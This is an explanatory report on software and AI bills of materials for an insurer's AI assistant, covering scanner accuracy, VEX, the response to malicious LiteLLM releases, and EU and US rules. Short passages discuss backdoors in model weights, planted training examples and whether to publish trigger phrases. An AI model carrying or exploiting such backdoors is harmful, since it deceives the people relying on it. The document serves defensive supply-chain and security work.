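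The insurer can look for unrecorded use in several places. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to download a list of usage by access key and model, which would reveal forgotten programs on the insurer's own accounts. Searching the insurer's code for model names should find many others, because 94% of the changes in Kim's study involved editing source code where developers had written the name directly. Network logs can show connections to AI services from office computers, including those made through a browser.

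The insurer can also search for its own name and web addresses in public sources such as code repositories, internet scans and the logs of website security certificates. *Exposed by Design* found about 640 active MCP servers using such sources.

None of these methods would find a handler who photographs a letter and uploads it to a chatbot from a personal phone. The insurer could learn about that only by asking its staff.

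## How inventories are used to find flaws and respond to attacks

Security teams routinely use a program to compare their whole inventory with databases of known flaws, most of which developers introduced by accident. They also use the inventory in emergencies, when they need to find every copy of one malicious version of a component and may have only hours to do it.

### Matching versions to known flaws

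Suppose the insurer's gateway library is LiteLLM, and its lock file specifies version 1.82.6, the last clean release before the March attack. A routine scan would go like this:

1. The scanner reads LiteLLM's name and version from the SBOM.
2. It looks up LiteLLM in a vulnerability database. Each flaw there has an identifier, usually a CVE number, and a range of affected versions.
3. It finds CVE-2026-42208. According to LiteLLM, this flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so the scanner raises an alert.
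4. Somebody decides whether the flaw matters to the insurer. It is in the part of LiteLLM's gateway server that checks users' keys, so it does no harm if the assistant never runs that server.
5. If the flaw does matter, the team installs version 1.83.7 or later, tests the assistant and rebuilds it.

In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier. A team that followed this advice and then stopped updating avoided the malware but kept a flaw that could let an attacker insert commands into LiteLLM's database queries.

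Matching also depends on the database being accurate. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* lists version 1.83.7 both as affected and as the version that fixes the flaw. A scanner using that affected range would flag the fixed version as vulnerable.

Scanners often report different flaws for the same system. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on the same 48 container images and got totals ranging from 191 flaws to 18,680. The two most similar tools, Trivy and Grype, had 69% of their combined findings in common. For groups of five tools, the overlap was never more than 3.4%.

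The tools' databases explained more of this disagreement than any other factor the researchers tested. The more two tools' databases overlapped, the more findings they shared, with a correlation of 0.88. But Zhou and colleagues found that Trivy and Grype agreed almost perfectly when they started from lock files. That is probably because a lock file contains only packages with exact names and versions, while a container image also holds operating-system packages, which databases describe in more varied ways. Whatever the reason, the number of alerts is a poor measure of how safe the insurer's image is.

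### What happens to 100 alerts

Zhou and colleagues presented their study of 2,414 projects at the CODASPY security conference in June 2026. They also checked whether the scanners' alerts were correct, using accurate SBOMs so that missing packages and wrong versions couldn't distort the result.

Researchers picked 16 projects, four each in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and examined the code behind every scanner alert. Of 113 alerts, nine were true and 104 (92.0%) were false, mostly because the project never used the flawed code. For example, one Ruby project used a small part of activesupport, a large library for web applications. The scanners raised ten alerts about that library, almost all concerning attacks through web requests, but the project never loaded the modules that had those flaws.

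The researchers then kept only the alerts for which the project used the flawed functions. This left 42, including all nine true ones. They report that this cut false alerts by 61.9%, but by their own counts it removed 71 of the 104 false alerts, or 68%. The published figure is closer to the share of all alerts removed, 62.8%.

The table shows what each figure would mean for 100 alerts:

| | True alerts | False alerts | Total |
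|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| After filtering, using the published 61.9% | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| After filtering, using the paper's counts | 8 | 29 | 37 |

The filter saves a lot of work, but about four in five of the remaining alerts are still false.

The 92% figure comes from a small sample. Seven of the nine true alerts were in two projects, and without those projects the false share would have been 98%. All the true Python alerts came from one project. The alerts also aren't independent, since a single outdated library can produce ten of them. Most of the insurer's alerts will probably be false, but the share may not be close to 92%.

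There is even less evidence that filtering loses no true alerts. The filter kept all nine in the sample, but a filter that misses a quarter of true alerts would still do that about 7.5% of the time. The researchers also decided which alerts were true by reading code and tracing function calls, much as the filter does, so both could miss the same ones. The study did not cover code that a program loads or chooses while it runs, and AI software often does this. For example, a pickle file can call functions that the assistant's own code never mentions.

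An alert that the team dismissed can also become relevant later, if the insurer's developers start using another part of the library and their code reaches the flaw. The team therefore has to rerun the filter with each build.

Running this check automatically requires a database that names the flawed functions. Most advisories describe them only in ordinary prose, if at all. The Go language's database does list them, so Zhou and colleagues built an automatic filter for Go and tried it on 12 well-known projects. It cut 121 alerts to 31, a 74% reduction. For the monitoring program Prometheus, ten alerts became one. The researchers did not report checking the 90 dismissed alerts by hand, so the test is better evidence that the filter can run automatically than that its results are correct. The insurer's software is mostly in Python, where somebody would still have to read many of the advisories.

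The databases are also growing quickly. The CVE list gains tens of thousands of entries a year, though attackers appear to exploit only a small share of them.

That share can't be compared directly with the 8% of alerts that were true, because attackers may never have used some of the flaws that are reachable in the insurer's assistant, and they may be using others that the assistant never reaches. The insurer should start with flaws that are both reachable and used by attackers. It can't ignore the rest, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after it is published.

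### Letting the producer answer

Thousands of companies may receive the same alert about LiteLLM. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format that lets a producer publish whether a flaw affects its product, so the companies don't each have to investigate. A VEX statement names a product and a flaw and gives the status as "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". For "not affected", the producer can give a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the flawed component.

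In May 2026, LiteLLM told its users that the poisoned Mistral package had not affected it, but it did so in a blog post that someone at each company had to find and read. If LiteLLM had issued a VEX statement, the insurer's scanner could have closed any related alert automatically.

Zhou and colleagues object that VEX conveys an answer without checking it. In their view, it moves the work of investigating alerts from customers to producers and leaves the problem of false alerts unsolved. Moving the work could still be worthwhile, because the producer knows its own code and one good investigation can serve every customer. The lack of checking is more worrying, because a producer with a long backlog has an incentive to choose "not affected", and the insurer would find it hard to tell whether the producer had investigated carefully.

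Sometimes the producer can't give one answer that holds for every customer. CVE-2026-35030, a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway server, let attackers get past the login check, but only at companies that had turned on an optional setting. The insurer would have had to check its own configuration to find out whether it was exposed.

VEX also seems to be rare in practice. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* looked for real CycloneDX bills of materials containing VEX data and found none, although companies such as Cisco publish separate VEX documents. In *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), open-source maintainers supported the idea if tools produced the statements automatically. Some thought VEX redundant because scanners such as Grype already report flaws, but these scanners report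 that a version matches a known flaw, and the main benefit of VEX is that it can tell the customer whether that flaw affects the product.

*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) describes an attempt to generate VEX statements automatically from AIBOMs. It reports that the system took a tenth as long as manual assessment. It also acknowledges that some people no longer trust VEX to narrow alerts down to the 3–5% that attackers could exploit.

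### Getting the fix installed

A correct alert helps only if someone installs the fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects that use Maven, a package manager for Java, take to do so. Some flaws were announced publicly weeks or months before a fixed version existed, so until then even a perfect inventory could only have helped its owner learn that they were exposed.

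For other flaws, the fixed version came out before the flaw was announced, but most projects had not installed it by then. They updated on their usual schedule, and most of the delay came before anyone opened an update request. The few projects that used GitHub's Dependabot tool to propose each new version adopted fixes soonest, though they may also have been better run in other ways. Even so, the insurer could probably shorten its delays more by having a tool open update requests automatically than by buying a better scanner.

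### Searching for LiteLLM 1.82.7

Attackers published the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 on Tuesday 24 March 2026. Suppose the insurer saves an SBOM with every build and scans its servers and laptops each Sunday. Its security team hears about the attack on Wednesday morning and searches all the saved SBOMs, including those for builds that are no longer running.

The team also has to search for 1.82.8. Version 1.82.7 was the newest release for only 13 minutes before 1.82.8 came out, and both stayed available for another 2 hours 19 minutes, so most people who installed the newest version during the attack would have received 1.82.8.

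The team also has to search projects that did not choose LiteLLM themselves. Snyk lists about ten other projects that moved to exclude the two bad versions that same day. One was MLflow, which the insurer uses to keep its lineage records, so MLflow itself could have brought the malware onto the training server.

The results might look like this:

| System | What happened on 24 March (UTC) | What the inventory shows | Where else to look |
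|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | The team rebuilt it from its lock file | 1.82.6, which is clean | No need |
| Fraud-detection tool | The team rebuilt it at 10:45 without a lock file | 1.82.7, brought in by another package | No need |
| Build server | A ten-minute test job at 12:50 installed 1.82.8 and then deleted it | No match | The job's log |
| Developer's laptop | An MCP server installed 1.82.8 at 11:00 in a temporary folder | No match in Sunday's scan | The package manager's stored downloads |
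| Forgotten test copy | It restarted and installed the newest version | No record of this system | Network logs showing a connection to the attackers' server |

Searching the inventory finds LiteLLM in the fraud-detection tool within minutes, even though the tool's builders never chose it and might not have thought to check for it. The other three infected systems don't appear in the results.

For build servers, LiteLLM's notice included two scripts that volunteers had written, one for GitHub and one for GitLab. They open the log of every job that ran during the attack and look for the two bad versions. This is the right place to look, but the scripts can miss infected jobs:

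- Their default search period ends at 12:44, so they would miss the insurer's job at 12:50. PyPI did not block the packages until 13:11, and LiteLLM's own notice warned about installations as late as 16:00.
- They look for "litellm-1.82.8" but not "litellm==1.82.8", which is how some package managers print it.
- If somebody has deleted a log, or the script lacks permission to open it, the script skips that job and may still finish with "No matches found."

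The insurer should change the search period and pattern, and count the logs that the script couldn't read.

Container images need an exact identifier too. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images for a time during the October attack on LiteLLM. If the insurer's inventory lists an image only as "main-stable", the team can't tell whether a server fetched it before, during or after the attack. They could tell from the image's hash.

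### Why a weekly inventory misses short-lived packages

PyPI offered the malicious versions for only about two and a half hours, but the copies stayed on people's machines until somebody removed them. The chance that a regular scan finds a copy depends on how long the copy stays. If it is there for t hours and scans happen every T hours, and nothing ties its arrival to the schedule, the chance is:

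t ÷ T, up to a maximum of 100%

| How long the package stays | Weekly scan | Daily scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, in a build job | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 hours, in a temporary container | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| 3 days, on a laptop | 42.9% | 100% |
| 2 weeks, on a server | 100% | 100% |

Scanning more often helps with laptops but does little for build jobs, which matter because they often hold publishing credentials. Responders can use an SBOM saved with each build to find bad packages in the finished product, but it may leave out tools that a job installed and then discarded.

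An install log solves the problem because it records each package when it arrives, even if the package is soon removed. The insurer could get one by making every machine download packages through the insurer's own server, called a private mirror. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which offers a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends a mirror that provides only approved versions. Such a mirror could block a bad version and record which machines had already downloaded it. It would not record downloads by a laptop set to fetch packages directly from PyPI.

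### Replacing the keys

According to Snyk, the March malware also installed a separate backdoor, disguised as a telemetry service, that checked the attackers' server every five minutes for another program to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM would leave this backdoor in place, but the next inventory scan would show the machine as clean.

Datadog Security Labs therefore advises assuming that any machine or build job that installed a bad version exposed all its credentials. For the insurer's build server, these could include cloud keys, database passwords and access keys for hosted models, even though the infected job lasted only ten minutes.

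Speed matters more here than a complete list. In October the attacker was trying stolen Amazon keys within hours, so if the insurer waited until the next morning to start its search, it would be too late to prevent that. It should replace the most powerful keys as soon as it has good reason to suspect a machine is compromised, then finish the search.

To replace exposed keys quickly, the team needs to know which keys each machine could read. A bill of materials doesn't contain that information, so the insurer needs a separate list of its credentials. The list should also show which programs use each key, because replacing a key can stop any program that still uses the old one.

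### Waiting before installing

Another approach is to delay installing new releases. A package manager can refuse any version less than, say, three days old, which gives researchers time to find malware. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how Dependabot and several package managers, including npm and uv, added this feature in 2025 and 2026 because of supply-chain attacks.

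In the 2026 attacks on Python packages, the bad releases of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Agent Framework were all gone from PyPI within four hours. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have prevented these infections, provided that every machine enforced the delay.

If everybody waited, though, there might be nobody left to notice the malware. FutureSearch's engineer found the March attack only because he had installed a version that was six minutes old. Automatic scanning reduces this problem. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's tools detected the malicious versions within seconds of publication, but Sonatype is describing its own product and doesn't mention how often the tools raise false alarms. PyPI also relies on researchers who regularly scan new packages, so discovery doesn't depend entirely on victims.

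If the new release fixes a flaw, waiting would leave the insurer exposed for three more days. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with vulnerability scanning. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, skip the delay by default for security updates. Skipping the delay works only if somebody has recorded the flaw. Routine scanning also helps defend against malicious releases, because it identifies the updates that shouldn't wait and so makes the delay safer to use.

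### When there is no entry to match

Before anyone reported the March malware, a scan of the insurer's laptop would have correctly listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 but raised no alert, because the public databases had no entry for it. Schaumann (2026, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*) forwarded a full public advisory to a security mailing list the next day.

Attackers can also try to slow discovery. Snyk found that, in March, attackers used 73 hijacked accounts to post 88 comments on the first public GitHub report in less than two minutes. They then used the LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report.

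Even the producer may have good reason to withhold information. LiteLLM now gives customers of its private registry the fixes for its most severe flaws before announcing them, because AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to attack systems that lack it. Until the announcement, companies using the public version have neither the fix nor a database entry warning them of the flaw.

Vulnerability databases usually have no entries for faults in models and datasets, so a scanner that relies on them would find no entry for a backdoor in Example-7B's weights or planted examples in insurance-qa. The databases do cover the software around a model, so the scanner can warn the insurer about the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode.

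The AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of failures in models and datasets. One early entry concerns gender bias in the language model BERT. In 2023 the security company Robust Intelligence launched the AI Risk Database, which published test results for public models. Neither database plays nearly as large a role for AI models as the CVE list does for software.

Lack of effort is part of the reason, but affected models are also harder to list than affected software releases. Software versions come in order, so a short range like "1.81.16 to 1.83.6" covers every affected release, whereas a model's descendants have unrelated names, belong to different owners and may not be public. An entry for a backdoor in Example-7B could give the model's identifier and hashes, but the insurer would need its own lineage record to connect that entry to claims-model.

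Even then, the match would only show that claims-model might have the backdoor, because fine-tuning removes some faults and leaves others. Function-call analysis can't help, because a backdoor isn't in a function the insurer could avoid calling. A useful database entry would include a test, such as the trigger phrase and the response to look for. But publishing the trigger would tell attackers how to activate the backdoor, so the database might have to share it privately first, much as LiteLLM does with its fixes.

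### Do organisations with inventories fare better?

There is very little direct evidence that organisations with SBOMs respond faster or suffer less harm. The Log4j inquiry provided none, because no SBOM user it asked reported using an SBOM to find the flaw.

Research since then has mostly examined the records and tools. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, lists 18 papers that mention SBOMs as a way to manage vulnerabilities. These mentions show that researchers expect SBOMs to help, but they are not evidence of a measured benefit. Most of the studies it reviewed reported that few organisations used SBOMs for supply-chain security, which would make it difficult to compare organisations that use them with those that don't.

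The 2026 attacks could have provided better evidence, but victims have disclosed too little about their losses for anyone to compare organisations with and without an SBOM. When Martin wrote about the October attack five days later, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

A fair comparison would need to follow similar organisations through the same attack and record when each found its last affected machine and replaced its last exposed key. It would also need to separate the effect of the inventory from the effects of more staff or better procedures.

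The insurer can test its own inventory before that study is done. It could pick a package at random, time how long the team takes to list every system that contains it, and then check some of the systems the team left off the list.

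## What governments and buyers require, and what organisations do

The insurer can test its own inventory, but it can't see what is inside the products it buys. For the document database, the hosted models and Example-7B, it relies on the suppliers' records, if they keep any. As of December 2026, few laws require suppliers to keep such records, and hardly any give customers a right to see them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models and datasets | Who may see the record |
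|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty binding from 11 December 2027 | Not mentioned in the SBOM duty | Authorities on request; customers if the manufacturer agrees |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Both | Authorities; companies using the system get a narrower set of information |
| US federal purchasing | Each agency decides whether to ask for SBOMs | Not mentioned | The agency, if its contract says so |
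| US medical devices | Binding since March 2023 | Software components only | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| G7 list for AI | Voluntary | Both | Whoever the author chooses |

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". Authorities that check products can ask for the SBOM if they give reasons, but manufacturers don't have to publish it or give it to customers.

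The EU minimum of listing only top-level dependencies is a weak requirement. The insurer's fraud-detection tool contained LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. If a vendor had sold the insurer that tool, the vendor's SBOM could have met the minimum without listing LiteLLM. CISA also asks for transitive dependencies, but its 2026 edition creates no new legal requirements.

The Act applies only to commercially supplied products. The insurer built the assistant for its own staff, so it won't have to give anyone an SBOM for it. The vendor of the document database probably will, if it sells software that the insurer installs on its own servers.

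In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the EU Cyber Resilience Act. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance generally excludes software that a company runs remotely for its users, unless the manufacturer designed the remote processing and its product needs it to work. For example, if a database vendor adds a search feature based on a language model, the model service counts as part of the product if the vendor built it, but another company's hosted model falls outside the Act.

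The guidance also treats a manufacturer's build systems as internal operations. The SBOM duty would therefore not require a manufacturer to list the scanner on its build server, which is where the March attack on LiteLLM began.

The wording leaves a gap for AI. A model file inside an installed product might count as one of its components, but the SBOM duty doesn't specify this, and a training dataset isn't in the product. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how this Act and the AI Act fit together.

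Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products sold before that date. The Act does not require them to keep the list of components that would help them find the affected products until 15 months later.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires much more information about models and data, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the developer of such a system must document its architecture, software components, training methods, training datasets, data provenance and testing. The insurer's document assistant probably isn't high-risk. A system that priced life or health cover for individuals would be, and the insurer would have to produce the documentation even if only its own staff used the system.

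According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include publishing a summary of the training content, have applied since August 2025.

The Act doesn't require an AIBOM. Another law firm's note, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests that a record based on the G7 list could help a company meet some of the Act's documentation duties. Documentation written for the Act is less likely to serve as an AIBOM, because a developer can satisfy the Act with ordinary prose, which a program can't reliably search for every model descended from Example-7B.

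### What changed in the United States in January

Until January 2026, US agencies had to collect signed statements from software suppliers about their development practices, and SBOMs where appropriate. On 23 January, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by the director of the White House budget office, withdrew the two memos that had set these rules.

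Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may also require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, the memo advises asking for an SBOM of the running environment, which would be more useful in an emergency than a list from the last release. The memo doesn't mention models or datasets, so an agency that wants those recorded has to add its own contract terms.

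Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the change as a move from uniform requirements to a separate approach for each agency. This may reduce paperwork for suppliers that sell to only one agency, but those that sell to several may have to answer a different questionnaire for each.

The clearest US mandate covers medical devices. Morgan Lewis explains that since March 2023, anyone seeking approval for a covered device has had to give the FDA an SBOM listing the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The FDA can refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient.

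The Commerce Department proposed that importers and manufacturers file a bill of materials each year to show that certain parts of their connected vehicles had no links to China or Russia. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, effective from March 2025, instead requires them to certify that they have checked their suppliers and to keep the evidence, which may be an SBOM, in case the department asks for it.

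### Voluntary lists and private contracts

The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis expects it to spread through contracts, purchasing rules and the questionnaires insurers send to customers.

Specialists welcomed it, with reservations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats estimated that it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed but said it handles running systems poorly. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber doubted how easily organisations could implement it. Both men have built AIBOM generators, so they stand to gain if buyers ask for AIBOMs. Allan Friedman thought its title was wrong, because elements that nobody has to supply aren't minimum elements.

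Private rules can have nearly as much force as law. Friedman and Leiserson point to the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. If the insurer takes premiums by card, it may already need such an inventory for its payment systems, though not for the assistant.

### Two ways to make AIBOMs normal

In their June 2026 memo for policymakers who want AIBOMs to become routine, Friedman and Leiserson argue that suppliers have formats for AIBOMs but no agreement on which fields everyone should fill in. Without that agreement, they say, companies may underinvest, or spend heavily on data that does little to reduce risk. Friedman led work on SBOMs at two US agencies and now also advises companies on supply chains.

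Under the supplier-led proposal, a non-profit would bring together model developers, cloud companies, security specialists and buyers to settle the list of fields. The memo includes a draft law giving an official 540 days to publish the list, after considering 21 suggested fields (12 on datasets and nine on models). Within another 180 days, contracts for AI systems would have to require an AIBOM. Even if a legislature passed the law now, the contract requirement might not take effect until late 2028.

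The memo treats recording names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers as achievable today. It describes a dataset's original sources, lineage and processing history as important but too hard to record consistently to be required broadly. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the information the insurer would need if someone found planted examples in an older dataset that the creators of insurance-qa had copied.

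The buyer-led proposal could start sooner because it doesn't need an agreed list. A contract would require the supplier to keep an inventory of everything in its AI system, including "software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools, and services". This wording would cover the weather company's MCP server, which a list of installed packages misses. The inventory would have to be good enough for the supplier to assess a new flaw promptly. The supplier would also have to keep a machine-readable SBOM.

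The customer could ask the supplier to act on a new warning or answer a question about a particular component, but wouldn't receive the inventory itself. For example, a European company might ask for assurance that none of the training data was collected outside a data-protection regime. The memo compares this with a US law under which government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware from three named Chinese companies.

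The proposal's weak point is that the buyer has to trust the supplier's claims. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this, and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would discourage lying. These measures may deter a supplier that knows its inventory is bad, but they do less when a supplier doesn't realise that half the packages are missing. The proposal also relies on the kind of supplier statement that the US government had stopped requiring five months earlier.

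Friedman and Leiserson want governments to pursue both proposals together. They worry that a working group would lose direction if no buyers were waiting for its result, and that buyers would each ask for something different if they demanded AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on the contents. In their plan, suppliers first keep an inventory for internal use and later have to share it in a standard form.

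### Who produces records, and who uses them

The Linux Foundation surveyed 412 organisations in 2021 for *The State of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) and Cybersecurity Readiness* and found that 47% were producing or using SBOMs. This figure is much quoted but now five years old. The Linux Foundation hosts the SPDX project, so it had an interest in the subject, and organisations that cared about SBOMs were probably more likely to answer. The figure also doesn't separate organisations that produce SBOMs, such as a vendor that attaches one to every release, from those that use them, such as a bank that searches its suppliers' SBOMs when it hears of a flaw.

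Legal mandates are better evidence that organisations produce software bills of materials (SBOMs) than that anyone uses them. In the US, makers of medical devices that the law covers must submit an SBOM to the FDA to get approval. But the SBOM may never reach the hospital that buys the device, and a hospital that receives one may not have the software to search it.

Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements, but they don't name any or give a percentage for AIBOM adoption. They also report that more than 24 SBOM tools signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and that a tracker run by Cybeats listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026. These figures count tools and rules, so they don't show how many organisations actively use SBOMs.

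The best-known companies have mostly started by signing their models, as IBM does with Granite and NVIDIA does with the models in its catalogue. But a signature doesn't list the datasets or earlier models that went into each one.

There is even less evidence that organisations use SBOMs, as the Log4j inquiry and later research showed. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws significantly faster than those without, but gives no measurements. A mandate to produce records won't by itself lead buyers to use them, because buyers also need staff and software to search them.

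### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Suppliers object that a full record would give away trade secrets. In AI, the sharpest dispute is over training data. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as secret, so the fields for this information will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and have suppliers mark the gaps, hoping that visible gaps and pressure from buyers will change this practice.

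A supplier can disclose a record without publishing it. The European Union lets manufacturers keep SBOMs private, though authorities can still ask for them. CISA accepts access controls that keep out unauthorised readers, and wants authors who withhold security information to give customers a way to ask about it. A customer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it lacks essential details.

A supplier reveals even less by answering a narrow question. Example Lab could tell the insurer whether it had trained Example-7B on insurance-qa without revealing any other dataset. But after every warning, the insurer would have to ask every supplier a new question and wait for answers, while an attacker might already be trying the insurer's keys.

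The worry about attackers is partly justified. Someone who obtained the insurer's SBOM could compare it with public lists of flaws and see that LiteLLM 1.82.6 has a known weakness, which would save them some searching. But the SBOM wouldn't have helped the attackers who poisoned Python packages in 2026, because they collected keys from whoever installed the packages. The insurer has good reason to keep its SBOM confidential, but not to avoid making one.

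### The cost to small and volunteer developers

Much of the software in an AI system comes from people who publish it for free. If they had to produce legal paperwork, some would probably stop.

The European Union mostly exempts open-source developers from manufacturers' duties. Those duties apply to free open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, and people who only contribute code to another person's project have none. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. According to Orrick, a donation link doesn't by itself make a project commercial, even if donations exceed costs. If a company offers both a paid and a free version of its software, it has the lighter duties for the free one.

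Small companies that sell software get less relief. They still have to draw up an SBOM, although the Commission is to provide a simplified form for their technical documentation. A free tool can do most of the work of drawing up the SBOM if the company has a good lock file, but a company without one may first have to reorganise how it builds its software.

The exemption for volunteers leaves the work to the manufacturers that use their code, who have to check the components they build into their products. Some manufacturers will probably send the volunteers questionnaires. The exemption also means the Act will do little about the empty model cards on Hugging Face, since a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be supplying it commercially.

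### Paperwork in place of security

Vought makes the bluntest case against compulsory records. In his memo, he calls the old US rules "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. He gives no figures for what the rules cost or how far they failed to improve security. He also keeps the requirement for agencies to maintain a complete inventory, which they can hardly do in any depth for software they buy unless suppliers tell them what it contains. His objections are therefore stronger against signed statements about good practice than against lists of components.

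Measurements of SBOM tools support the objection more strongly than the memo does. Some widely used tools miss two-thirds of the packages in a typical Python project, but their output can still be a valid SBOM. Friedman and Leiserson count it as an advantage that buyers can easily verify compliance by checking that an SBOM exists and is well formed. But if that is all anyone checks, a supplier has no reason to pay for a more accurate list. A buyer could reduce the problem by installing the product on a test machine and comparing a few of the installed packages with the SBOM.

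A security team might reasonably prefer to spend its money on access controls and isolation. If the gateway library runs separately from other software and can read only two keys, each with a low spending limit, an attacker who poisons a release can steal little. This is true even before anyone has reported the malicious version, when a search of the inventory would find nothing wrong. The second attack on LiteLLM, in October, supports this view because it relied on a key that had not been revoked and a token with far too many permissions.

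Even with these controls, the insurer can't isolate the gateway library on a test server it has forgotten about. Tight permissions also won't correct a fine-tuned model that gives wrong answers because of planted training examples. To fix that, the insurer has to know which dataset it used to fine-tune the model.

The European Union requires manufacturers both to produce an SBOM and to make products that guard against unauthorised access, expose as little as possible to attackers and limit the damage from an incident. The insurer has neither duty for its own assistant, so it has to decide how to divide the budget between an SBOM and these protections.
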